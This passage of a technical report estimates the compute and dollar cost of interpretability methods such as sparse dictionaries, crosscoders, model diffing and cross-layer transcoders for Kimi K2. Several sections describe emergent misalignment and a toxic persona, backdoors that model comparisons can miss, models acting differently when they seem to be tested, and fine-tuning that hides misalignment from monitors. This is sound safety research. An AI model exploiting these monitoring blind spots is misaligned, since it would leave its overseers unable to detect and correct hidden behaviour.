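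A learned subspace also needs controls for chance. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on an untrained model and got accuracies of up to 69 percent, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. The accuracy of these alignments fell to zero when the prompts or output format changed. The alignments found in Alpaca, a trained model, held when irrelevant text was added before the question and when the answers changed from yes and no to true and false. More flexible mappings call for more caution, because *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof that a sufficiently expressive mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

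*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, detects unnatural activations by fitting a normal distribution to ordinary activations and measuring how far each patched activation lies from its centre, allowing for the variation in each direction. By default, it flags distances above 2. The usual form of this distance grows with the number of dimensions, so an ordinary activation in a 512-dimensional subspace would be at a distance of about 23 and would be flagged. It is safer to set the threshold from held-out natural activations.

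### Dictionaries for one domain

A dictionary for a narrow subject can be trained on fewer tokens, which, unlike a projection, also reduces the number of forward passes. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens, so at the same number of latents, the medical ones needed 163 times less compute and storage. For 131,072 latents on the 9B model, training compute falls from 4.5 × 10¹⁹ to 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and storage for the activations falls from 115 TB to 0.7 TB.

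With similar numbers of active latents, the medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope's. Some of their latents responded to specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

The comparison seems to use medical text throughout, which favours dictionaries trained on it. The dataset had only about 50 million tokens, so little text was left for testing. The widest dictionary had about a million latents, which gives 47 activations per latent, far below the 1,200 that Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest. A better baseline would be a Gemma Scope dictionary fine-tuned on the same medical text, which would take no more compute.

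A dictionary trained on one domain can't learn features that never appear in its training text. If a model changes its medical advice because the prompt looks like a test, a dictionary trained on exam questions probably has no latent that would reveal this. Dictionaries trained on general web text can miss features too. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on pre-training text had no latents for refusal, while those trained on chats did.

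Tracking the reconstruction error on each new input can reveal some of these failures, because an unusually high error suggests that the input is outside the domain. But the error would barely change if the dictionary lacked a feature that makes up only a small part of the activation. For safety monitoring, a domain dictionary should therefore supplement a general one rather than replace it.

### Sharing dictionaries between layers

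Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so they may not need separate dictionaries. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) grouped layers whose activations pointed in similar directions and trained one dictionary per group. They still trained each dictionary on a billion activations, drawn at random from the layers in its group. Sorting L layers into G groups reduces the total compute from A + LC to A + GC, where A is the compute for the forward passes and C is the compute for training one dictionary.

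| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute before | Compute after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ | 53.7% |

Solving for A on the largest model gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in both cases. The forward passes' share of the total therefore rises from 14 to 30 percent, which limits how much compute further grouping could save.

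Sharing a dictionary among a group of layers raised the unexplained variance by about 1.5 percentage points compared with separate dictionaries, and automated interpretability scores were almost the same. Training smaller dictionaries on every layer with the same total compute was slightly worse than sharing. On Pythia 1B, it left 18.8 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 18.2 percent for the shared dictionaries, and damaged the model's predictions more. With the same ratio of layers to groups, K2 would need about 23 dictionaries instead of 61, but Ghilardi and colleagues tested no model larger than a billion parameters.

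Researchers can also leave out some layers, which saves the most compute with a cross-layer transcoder. Covering ten adjacent layers of K2 would take 65 encoder and decoder matrices instead of 1,952, a 30-fold reduction at the same number of latents per layer. The graph can show how latents interact within those ten layers, but it treats everything from earlier layers as an unexplained input. Patching the other layers on the same prompts would show whether an important step happens there.

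## Studying only what changed between two models

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pre-training, so it probably changes less of what the model represents. Someone who has already studied the base model might only need to study those changes, much as a programmer reviews the edited lines of a program. Researchers call this model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018.

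Most comparisons require running both models on the same text, which takes 4N FLOP per token instead of 2N. Any saving therefore has to come from using fewer tokens, training fewer latents or reading fewer of them. For two models with N active parameters and width d, and a dictionary of F latents, the costs per token are:

| Method | Running the models | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging activation differences | 4N | none |
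| Comparing an existing dictionary's latents | 4N | 4dF, with no training |
| Fine-tuning an existing dictionary | 2N | 12dF, on few tokens |
| Training a dictionary on the differences | 4N | 12dF, with a smaller F |
| Training a crosscoder on both models | 4N | 24dF |

The two models don't have to be in memory together. A researcher can run one, save its activations, and then run the other on the same text.

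### Averaging over a few tokens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the training data. Their method needs no dictionary:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the tuned model's and average over the texts. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
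3. Turn each vector into words. One way is to apply the model's own output layer to it. Another is to insert it into a prompt that repeats each word it contains, so that the model tries to name whatever the vector represents.
4. Add each vector to the tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, and see what it writes about.

The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, and others to give bad medical or financial advice. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify each model's training objective, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

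| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Most details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Difference results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary chat access | 50 | 39% | 1% |

On Kimi K2, running both models on these 50,000 tokens would take 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about one GPU-minute at the speed Goodfire measured. Storing only the running averages would take 72 kB. The steering takes longer. Minder and colleagues searched for the strongest setting that still produced coherent text, which takes about 200 short generations per vector. With the final samples, five vectors need about 1,500 generations, or 300,000 decoded tokens at 200 tokens each.

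For five of the false facts, the researchers also compared the tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. The agent did about as well as before, so an auditor may not need the exact checkpoint from before the suspicious training.

### Comparing an existing dictionary's latents

An average difference can show that a model now favours risky investments, but not which of its existing concepts produce this behaviour. If the base model already has a dictionary, researchers can run it on both models and see which latents have changed.

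OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, behaves badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for the model's middle layer, trained on activations from pre-training text. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

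One of the ten represented a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. It was active in every misaligned model examined.

Finding the candidates takes very little compute. If each prompt and its answer total 300 tokens, running two versions of K2 and a dictionary of this size takes 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Steering with 1,000 latents on 44 prompts means generating 44,000 answers. At 200 tokens each, that takes 5.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than 200 times as much.

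The saving is largest in reading latents. At the labelling prices estimated earlier, writing and checking a label for each of the 2.1 million latents would cost about $4,000. Doing the same for only the 1,000 candidates would cost about $2, and a person can examine the final ten by hand.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) suggests that such short lists are typical. Across several models, the average activation of only 7 to 27 percent of latents changed at all after narrow fine-tuning, and a small fraction of those latents accounted for most of the total change. Some latents also changed when the training examples were harmless, so a second model fine-tuned on correct answers is a useful control.

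An old dictionary can describe changes only in terms of the latents it already has. A new concept created by fine-tuning may appear only as a larger reconstruction error. The 44 prompts came from earlier work on emergent misalignment, so Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for. A researcher without such prompts could still rank the latents by how much they changed, but would have no behaviour to test them against.

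### Fine-tuning an old dictionary

Dictionaries trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned versions, according to research that Lindsey and colleagues cite. If the reconstruction error is much higher on a fine-tuned model, a researcher can continue training the dictionary on that model's activations.

McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from the old dictionaries. They report that training converged faster this way and that researchers can compare the new latents directly with the originals. Latents from two dictionaries trained from different random starts don't match up like this, even on the same model.

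They don't report how many tokens they used, so the K2 example below assumes 150 million, which is 5 percent of the number Goodfire harvested. The dictionary has 131,072 latents and covers one layer. The last column uses Goodfire's speed for the forward passes and 0.4 petaflop/s per GPU for training the dictionary.

| | Forward passes (FLOP) | Dictionary training (FLOP) | Storage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
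| Fresh dictionary, 3 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 43 TB | 500 |
| Fresh dictionary, 150 million tokens replayed 20 times | 9.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 TB | 47 |
| Fine-tuned old dictionary, 150 million tokens | 9.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 TB | 25 |

Compared with an ordinary fresh dictionary, fine-tuning is 20 times cheaper. But 150 million activations are close to what the rule of 1,200 per latent requires, so a fresh dictionary could probably reuse them too. Fine-tuning then saves only about half the GPU time, and the main reason to prefer it is that the latents stay comparable. (If the replay rule fails on K2, which nobody has tested, the larger saving applies.)

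Generating the text could take longer than all of this. If the new model has to produce all 150 million tokens and decodes at a tenth of prefill speed, generation takes about 240 GPU-hours.

A fine-tuned dictionary can also change because the text is new, even if the model represents everything as before. To separate the two causes, a researcher can fine-tune a second copy of the dictionary on the base model's activations for the same text, which takes another 25 GPU-hours. Latents that change only in the first copy probably reflect a change in the model.

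### Training a dictionary on the differences

If fine-tuning changed only a few things, a dictionary of the differences could be much smaller than a dictionary of either model. To build it, a researcher runs both models on the same text, subtracts one model's activations from the other's at each token, and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences.

A smaller dictionary doesn't always reduce the total compute, because the second model adds 2N FLOP per token. Suppose that describing the tuned model takes F latents and describing the differences takes F_Δ. With the same number of tokens, the difference dictionary takes less compute only if

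F − F_Δ > N / (6d)

This is the break-even width from before, 430,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B and 758,000 for K2. For a narrower dictionary, the extra forward passes would take more compute than omitting latents would save.

The difference dictionary compares more favorably if a smaller dictionary also needs less text. At 1,200 unique activations per latent, it takes less compute whenever it needs fewer than half as many latents. For example, a difference dictionary with 16,384 latents would need about 20 million tokens. Running two versions of K2 on those tokens and training on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, would take under eight GPU-hours and 290 GB of storage.

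One model's activations should be subtracted from the other's before any heavy compression. CLT-Forge's 8-bit storage introduced an error of 12.5 percent, which would obscure a difference only 5 percent as long as the activation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny change can also make the router send a token to a different expert, which could produce a large difference with little meaning.

Subtraction also discards a feature's starting level. A feature that rises from 0 to 2 gives the same difference as one that rises from 8 to 10, although the first might reflect a new behaviour and the second a slight exaggeration of an old one. To tell them apart, the researcher needs the original activations.

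### Crosscoders

A crosscoder keeps both activations. It has one set of latents for the two models but gives each latent separate encoder and decoder vectors in each:

z = TopK(W_base h_base + W_tuned h_tuned + b)

Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from z. A latent has 4d weights instead of 2d, so training takes 24dFT FLOP for T tokens. With 131,072 latents and 3 billion tokens on two versions of K2, this comes to about 1,000 GPU-hours and 86 TB of activations, both double what a fresh dictionary on one model needs.

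The lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors show which model's activations it helps to rebuild. If the base model's vector has a length near zero, the latent helps to rebuild only the tuned model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the others shared.

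Someone who read only the model-specific latents would have less than 1 percent of the dictionary to read, but most of those latents were not immediately interpretable. They would also miss a few thousand shared latents that pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, which may mean that the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

### Latents that only look new

Some of the apparently new latents were artefacts of training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found two ways the original training objective can make a concept shared by both models look new. This objective includes an L1 penalty on each latent, proportional to its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors.

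The penalty on decoder length can shrink a weak decoder vector to zero. Suppose a latent with an activation of 1 should have a decoder length of 10 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model. If the penalty is twice the decoder length c, training minimises (10 − c)² + 2c for the tuned model and (1 − c)² + 2c for the base model. The best lengths are 9 and 0. The concept then seems to be missing from the base model, although it is present there at a tenth of its strength in the tuned model.

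The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. The split doesn't change the L1 penalty, because the total decoder length stays the same. TopK discourages the split because it limits how many latents can be active, and the split uses two instead of one. BatchTopK does the same but sets the limit for a whole batch.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated, for each apparently new latent, the multiple of its direction that best helps explain the base model's activations. They divided this by the same quantity for the tuned model. The ratio should be near 0 for a truly new latent and near 1 for a shared one. In the table, an apparently new latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

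| Fine-tuning | L1: new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

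Claims about new latents from an L1 crosscoder, including the counts for Claude 3 Sonnet, therefore need this check. On the 2B model, the check took six H100-hours per crosscoder. By comparison, training the crosscoder took ten A100-hours, and collecting activations took eight H100-hours per model.

BatchTopK has the opposite bias because it keeps the latents that most reduce the total error across both models. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats a new one that reduces it by 1.0 in the tuned model only, so finding no new latents doesn't prove that fine-tuning added nothing.

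Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat behaviour the Gemma latents captured. They added the chat version of every latent to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the real chat model's. This closed 78 percent of the gap in KL divergence over nine tokens at the start of each answer, but only 59 percent over whole answers, where the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the latents did.

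Many of the new latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents that looked new. Skipping the turn markers when comparing the two models would therefore discard much of what chat training changed, although skipping some special tokens, as Gemma Scope does, may suit an ordinary dictionary.

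### Larger and unrelated models

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to match stretches of text with the same meaning.

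They reserved some latents for each model instead of deciding afterwards which latents were specific to it. In an artificial test with 102 model-specific concepts, this design found more of them than a standard crosscoder but also gave more false positives. On the real models, the design found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for American exceptionalism and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers as expected.

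The Llama–Qwen crosscoder had 131,072 latents and trained on 100 million pairs of activations. Both models have a width of 4,096, so the formulas give 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three GPU-hours at 0.4 petaflop/s. Training took little compute because the models are small and the run was short. The usual reason to expect a small dictionary is that the two models differ by a small update, which isn't true of unrelated models.

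Less detail is public about diffing the largest models. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card to follow how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

### Low-rank weight updates

Researchers can compare two models' weights without running either model. Subtracting K2's weights from those of a fine-tuned version takes about a trillion operations, as much as running K2 on 16 tokens. Interpreting the difference is much harder, unless the developer used a fine-tuning method that keeps the update simple.

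LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune models cheaply, freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + BA

A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is often 16 or less. For a 7,168 × 7,168 matrix, a rank-16 update has 229,000 numbers instead of 51 million. Each row of A is a direction that the update reads, and the matching column of B is a direction that it writes, much like the encoder and decoder vectors of a latent. A rank-16 update to one such matrix in each of K2's 61 layers would give 976 pairs of directions to examine.

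Those pairs are not unique, because many choices of A and B have the same product. A singular value decomposition picks a standard set, ordered by strength, but each pair may not match one concept. Later layers also process the change nonlinearly, so a low-rank change in the weights can cause complicated changes in activations. LoRA still makes comparisons more practical, because a server can hold one copy of the model and switch the small update on and off.

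Results from LoRA may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with both methods. LoRA moved the activations towards a direction associated with a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. The choice mattered less for the average-difference method. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues retrained three models with full fine-tuning and found slightly stronger traces than with LoRA.

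The change in activations can be low-rank too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that training on four unrelated kinds of bad examples drew on the same small subspace. Removing that subspace from the activations during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. These results all come from one model at one scale.

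### When the difference is too faint, too large or absent

Much of the evidence that comparing two models takes little compute comes from models fine-tuned on a single subject, and these may be unusually easy to read. Because every training example shares a theme, the model can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* supports this explanation with an experiment that took the direction of the average activation difference between the two models and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along it with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, but in two of three models it made them better on ordinary text.

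Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the traces substantially, and at equal parts the agent could no longer reliably identify the false facts. The added text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two models' learning much less. Mixing ordinary chats into the bad-advice training data made the traces fainter too, but the models stayed misaligned, so a harmful behaviour can persist while becoming harder to detect.

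Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in the average difference. A developer who finds no such trace can conclude that the model probably didn't go through narrow fine-tuning, but not that its behaviour is unchanged.

Long reinforcement learning could change a model so much that the difference is no longer small. Studying only the difference saves less compute as more latents are needed to describe it. If it needs as many latents as the tuned model itself, training a new dictionary on the tuned model takes less compute, because it requires running only one model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders become preferable to reusing a base dictionary as fine-tuning takes up a larger share of total compute.

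The one reinforcement-learning comparison in the table above shows a smaller change. Even by the looser test, a ratio below 0.6, only 22 latents were specific to the Qwen model after extended reinforcement learning, compared with 2,035 for Gemma's chat training. But the Qwen model could already reason before this training, and it has only 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has shown how much K2 Thinking differs from K2's base model.

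Even a perfect comparison misses flaws that both models share. Suppose poisoned pre-training data gave the base model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. If fine-tuning left the backdoor intact, the comparison would not show it. A comparison could also miss a backdoor added during fine-tuning if the trigger phrase never appears in the comparison text. The persona subspace was already present in the base model, so a comparison could show that fine-tuning had strengthened it but not that the base model was vulnerable.

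Someone who relies on differences between models therefore has to study the first model in full. In the K2 example, this takes 47 to 500 GPU-hours for one layer of the base model, then about 25 GPU-hours for each later version, or 50 with the control.

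## Drawing up a budget for a trillion-parameter model

The formulas for each method give FLOP and GPU-hours. A budget for Kimi K2 Thinking also requires the current price of GPU time, which is now higher than the $2 an hour assumed so far.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour if the customer prepays for a block of time and $6.88 on demand, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices to demand for Claude, open models such as Kimi K2.5, and newly funded AI companies.

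The budget below uses $2.74 per H100-hour. At Amazon's on-demand price, every dollar figure would be 2.5 times higher. Newer chips don't obviously lower the cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, about 3.5 times the H100 index. The B200 has roughly 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed and memory. The comparison is loose because the two prices come from different measures.

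### The budget

The estimates for running K2 use the speed Goodfire measured, which works out to 6.3 million tokens per GPU-hour. The estimates for dictionary training use a speed of 0.4 petaflop/s per GPU. Both patching rows use 1,000 pairs of 100-token prompts, ten times as many as in the earlier estimates.

| Analysis of K2 | FLOP | GPU memory | Stored activations | GPU-hours | Cost | Who can afford it |
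|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, all components | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 TB | none | 0.05 | $0.13 | Routine |
| Steering vector at one layer, with a sweep over strengths | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.55 TB | 2 MB | 2 | $5 | Routine |
| Probe, 70,000 prompts of 500 tokens | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.55 TB | 1 GB | 5.6 | $15 | Routine |
| Fine-tuning a million-latent dictionary after an update, 150 million tokens | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.55 TB | 2.2 TB | 33 | $90 | Routine |
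| One-layer dictionary, 1 million latents, 3 billion tokens | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.55 TB | 43 TB | 655 | $1,800 | Well-funded group |
| Separate transcoders on all layers, 30 million latents in total, 16 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 3.4 TB | streamed | 31,000 | $86,000 | Well-funded group |
| Exhaustive edge patching | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.55 TB | none | 365,000 | $1.0 million | Developer, for one question |
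| CLT, 30 million latents, 16 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10²³ | 55 TB | streamed | 461,000 | $1.3 million | Developer |
| CLT, 300 million latents, 160 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 550 TB | streamed | 46 million | $126 million | Out of reach |

The listed costs cover GPU time for one successful run, but not salaries, failed runs, disks or the time K2 takes to write any transcripts. Writing the new text for the fine-tune could add another $660, seven times the fine-tune's listed cost.

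The thirteen-cent figure for attribution patching is also misleading, because cloud providers usually rent whole servers. K2's weights at 16 bits need at least 26 GPUs, so a researcher would have to rent four eight-GPU servers, which together cost $88 an hour. The patching would take about five seconds, and loading the weights would take far longer.

Storage matters most for the one-layer dictionary. At the cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month used earlier, keeping its 43 TB costs $860 a month, which adds up to as much as the GPU bill after about two months. The one-layer dictionary is in the second group because of this storage bill and because few people train only one. Six versions at different levels of sparsity, all trained on one harvest of activations, would cost about $4,300. A university lab could afford that, but it would also need someone who can modify an inference server.

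Storing activations for the transcoders that cover every layer makes sense only if the team plans many runs. Ameisen and colleagues saved their activations to a distributed file system and loaded them during training. On K2, the inputs and outputs of all 61 MLPs for 16 billion tokens would fill 28 PB. At $20 per terabyte, the drives alone would cost $560,000, while running K2 over the text once costs $7,000. A team would have to reuse the data about 80 times to recover the price of the drives.

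### The CLT in full

Each latent in a CLT on K2 has one encoder vector and, on average, 31 decoder vectors of 7,168 numbers. That is 229,376 weights per latent, so 30 million latents have 6.9 trillion weights, more than six times as many as K2 itself. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token:

6 × 6.9 × 10¹² × 16 × 10⁹ = 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is 22 percent of the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for K2's pre-training. At the same speed and price, the pre-training would cost $5.8 million.

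The assumed speed is the least certain part of the $1.3 million estimate. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues' dense training ran at only 68 teraflop/s per GPU, and the CLT-Forge run on Llama was about as slow. At 68 teraflop/s, the K2 run would take 2.7 million GPU-hours and cost $7.4 million, nearly six times the figure in the table. A team would have to optimise its software heavily to get near $1.3 million.

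The answer moves even more with the number of latents and tokens:

| Latents | Tokens | Share of K2's pre-training compute | Cost | 80 GB GPUs needed for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.2 billion | 0.3% | $18,000 | 46 |
| 30 million | 3.2 billion | 4.4% | $250,000 | 690 |
| 30 million | 16 billion | 22% | $1.3 million | 690 |
| 300 million | 16 billion | 220% | $13 million | 6,900 |
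| 300 million | 160 billion | 2,200% | $126 million | 6,900 |

A CLT therefore takes "a fifth of training compute" only at one particular size. The first row covers every layer for $18,000, but with only 32,768 latents per layer. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents. Under that rule, training with ten times as many latents takes almost a hundred times as much compute.

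At small sizes, the cost of a one-layer dictionary is less sensitive to the number of latents, because running K2 takes most of the GPU time. Cutting the budget's dictionary from a million latents to 131,072 saves only about a quarter of the cost. A dictionary about as large as the one OpenAI trained for GPT-4 would cost $127,000, including the forward passes.

A larger model would increase some parts of the budget more than others. On Kimi K3, which is deeper than K2 but no wider, forward passes would take about three times as much computing time if the model ran as efficiently as K2, and the 30-million-latent CLT would take 1.5 times as much.

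### What sparse kernels save, and what memory still forbids

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels could cut a CLT's FLOP by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 30 for K2. If the backward passes also skip inactive latents, the total could fall 96-fold, to 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Training would then cost about $20,000 at full speed, including the forward passes through K2. But with the 2.9-fold time saving that Zhuo and colleagues measured, the K2 run would still cost $440,000.

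Neither figure makes the CLT accessible to a small group, because the weights, gradients and optimiser averages still take up 55 TB. Holding them requires about 690 GPUs with 80 GB each, regardless of how much arithmetic the training involves. Training for longer on a single server doesn't solve this, because eight such GPUs can hold the training state of only about 350,000 latents. That is 5,700 per layer, fewer than the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

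Reducing the memory means changing the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that linear maps between layers, shared by all latents, might replace each latent's separate decoder vectors for every later layer. On K2, the dictionary would then have 430 billion weights in its encoders and decoders, plus 94 billion in the 1,830 maps. Training would fit on about 53 GPUs instead of 690. They didn't test the idea, and sharing decoder weights brought no improvement on GPT-2. On K2, though, the aim would be to save memory, so a dictionary that worked equally well would be enough.

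Separate transcoders are the simpler option. With the same numbers of latents and tokens, they use a fifteenth of the compute that the CLT does and fit on 43 GPUs. Their graphs are less compact, but Ameisen and colleagues expect researchers to make useful findings with these transcoders, and even with raw neurons.

### Access and repetition

Every item in the budget requires access to the model's weights. Moonshot AI has published K2's, so outsiders are limited by compute and engineering. With Claude, Gemini or GPT models, an outsider can't fit even the $5 steering vector, however much they spend, because it requires activations that the developers don't release. The developer would have to run the analysis or let outsiders run it on the developer's servers.

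Some analyses need the model's training data as well as its weights, because someone with only the weights may not know which unusual documents to include in the text used to train a dictionary.

How often the work must be repeated matters as much as how much compute one run takes. Anthropic has been releasing a new version about every ten weeks. By late June, Anthropic (2026) had published a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The *System Card* for version 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) is dated September 1, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for the next version on November 11.

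Training the CLT in the budget on 690 GPUs would take four weeks at the assumed speed and more than five months at the speed of published runs, by which time two newer versions of the model would be out. If the new version is similar enough to the old one, fine-tuning an existing CLT on 5 percent of the tokens would take a day and a half and cost about $63,000. For probes, steering vectors and one-layer fine-tunes, the GPU bill for each release is around $100, so most of the cost is staff time to choose thresholds and check the results.

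An exhaustive edge search costs another million dollars for every new question or model version. A gradient screen followed by exact patching costs less than $50 in total on the same prompts, so even a developer has little reason to prefer the exhaustive search.

### What developers run on their own models

Published accounts of frontier models mostly describe methods from the half of the table that needs less compute. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to pick out the latents that mattered for a given behaviour, including latents for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. The autoencoder was trained on a snapshot of the model taken during post-training, so training it probably didn't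 delay the release.

Google's probes for Gemini and OpenAI's one-layer dictionary for GPT-4o also belong in the first two groups. The main exception is Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was one of the company's smaller models.

The table doesn't include a newer Anthropic method, which trains a language model to describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports its use in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

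A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same aim as a sparse autoencoder, to compress an activation and rebuild it. But, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, an English description takes the place of the code. The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives one activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z.
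- The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that allow a better reconstruction. This objective doesn't make the descriptions readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. A penalty then kept the descriptions close to normal language.

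The NLA's descriptions helped the team trace a bug in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages. The team then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

### What it costs to put activations into words

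Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose the cost of reinforcement learning for an open model, Gemma 3 27B. The training took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,600. It raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

Scaling that run by active parameters gives about 700 GPU-hours for K2, or 2,400 if K2 ran as inefficiently as it did in Goodfire's harvest. This would cost between $1,900 and $6,600, not counting the first stage of training. However, both parts of the NLA have to fit in memory while they train. For a layer two-thirds of the way through K2, they would have 1.7 trillion parameters together and need about 14 TB, or 174 GPUs. An NLA's memory requirement therefore falls between those of the separate transcoders and the CLT.

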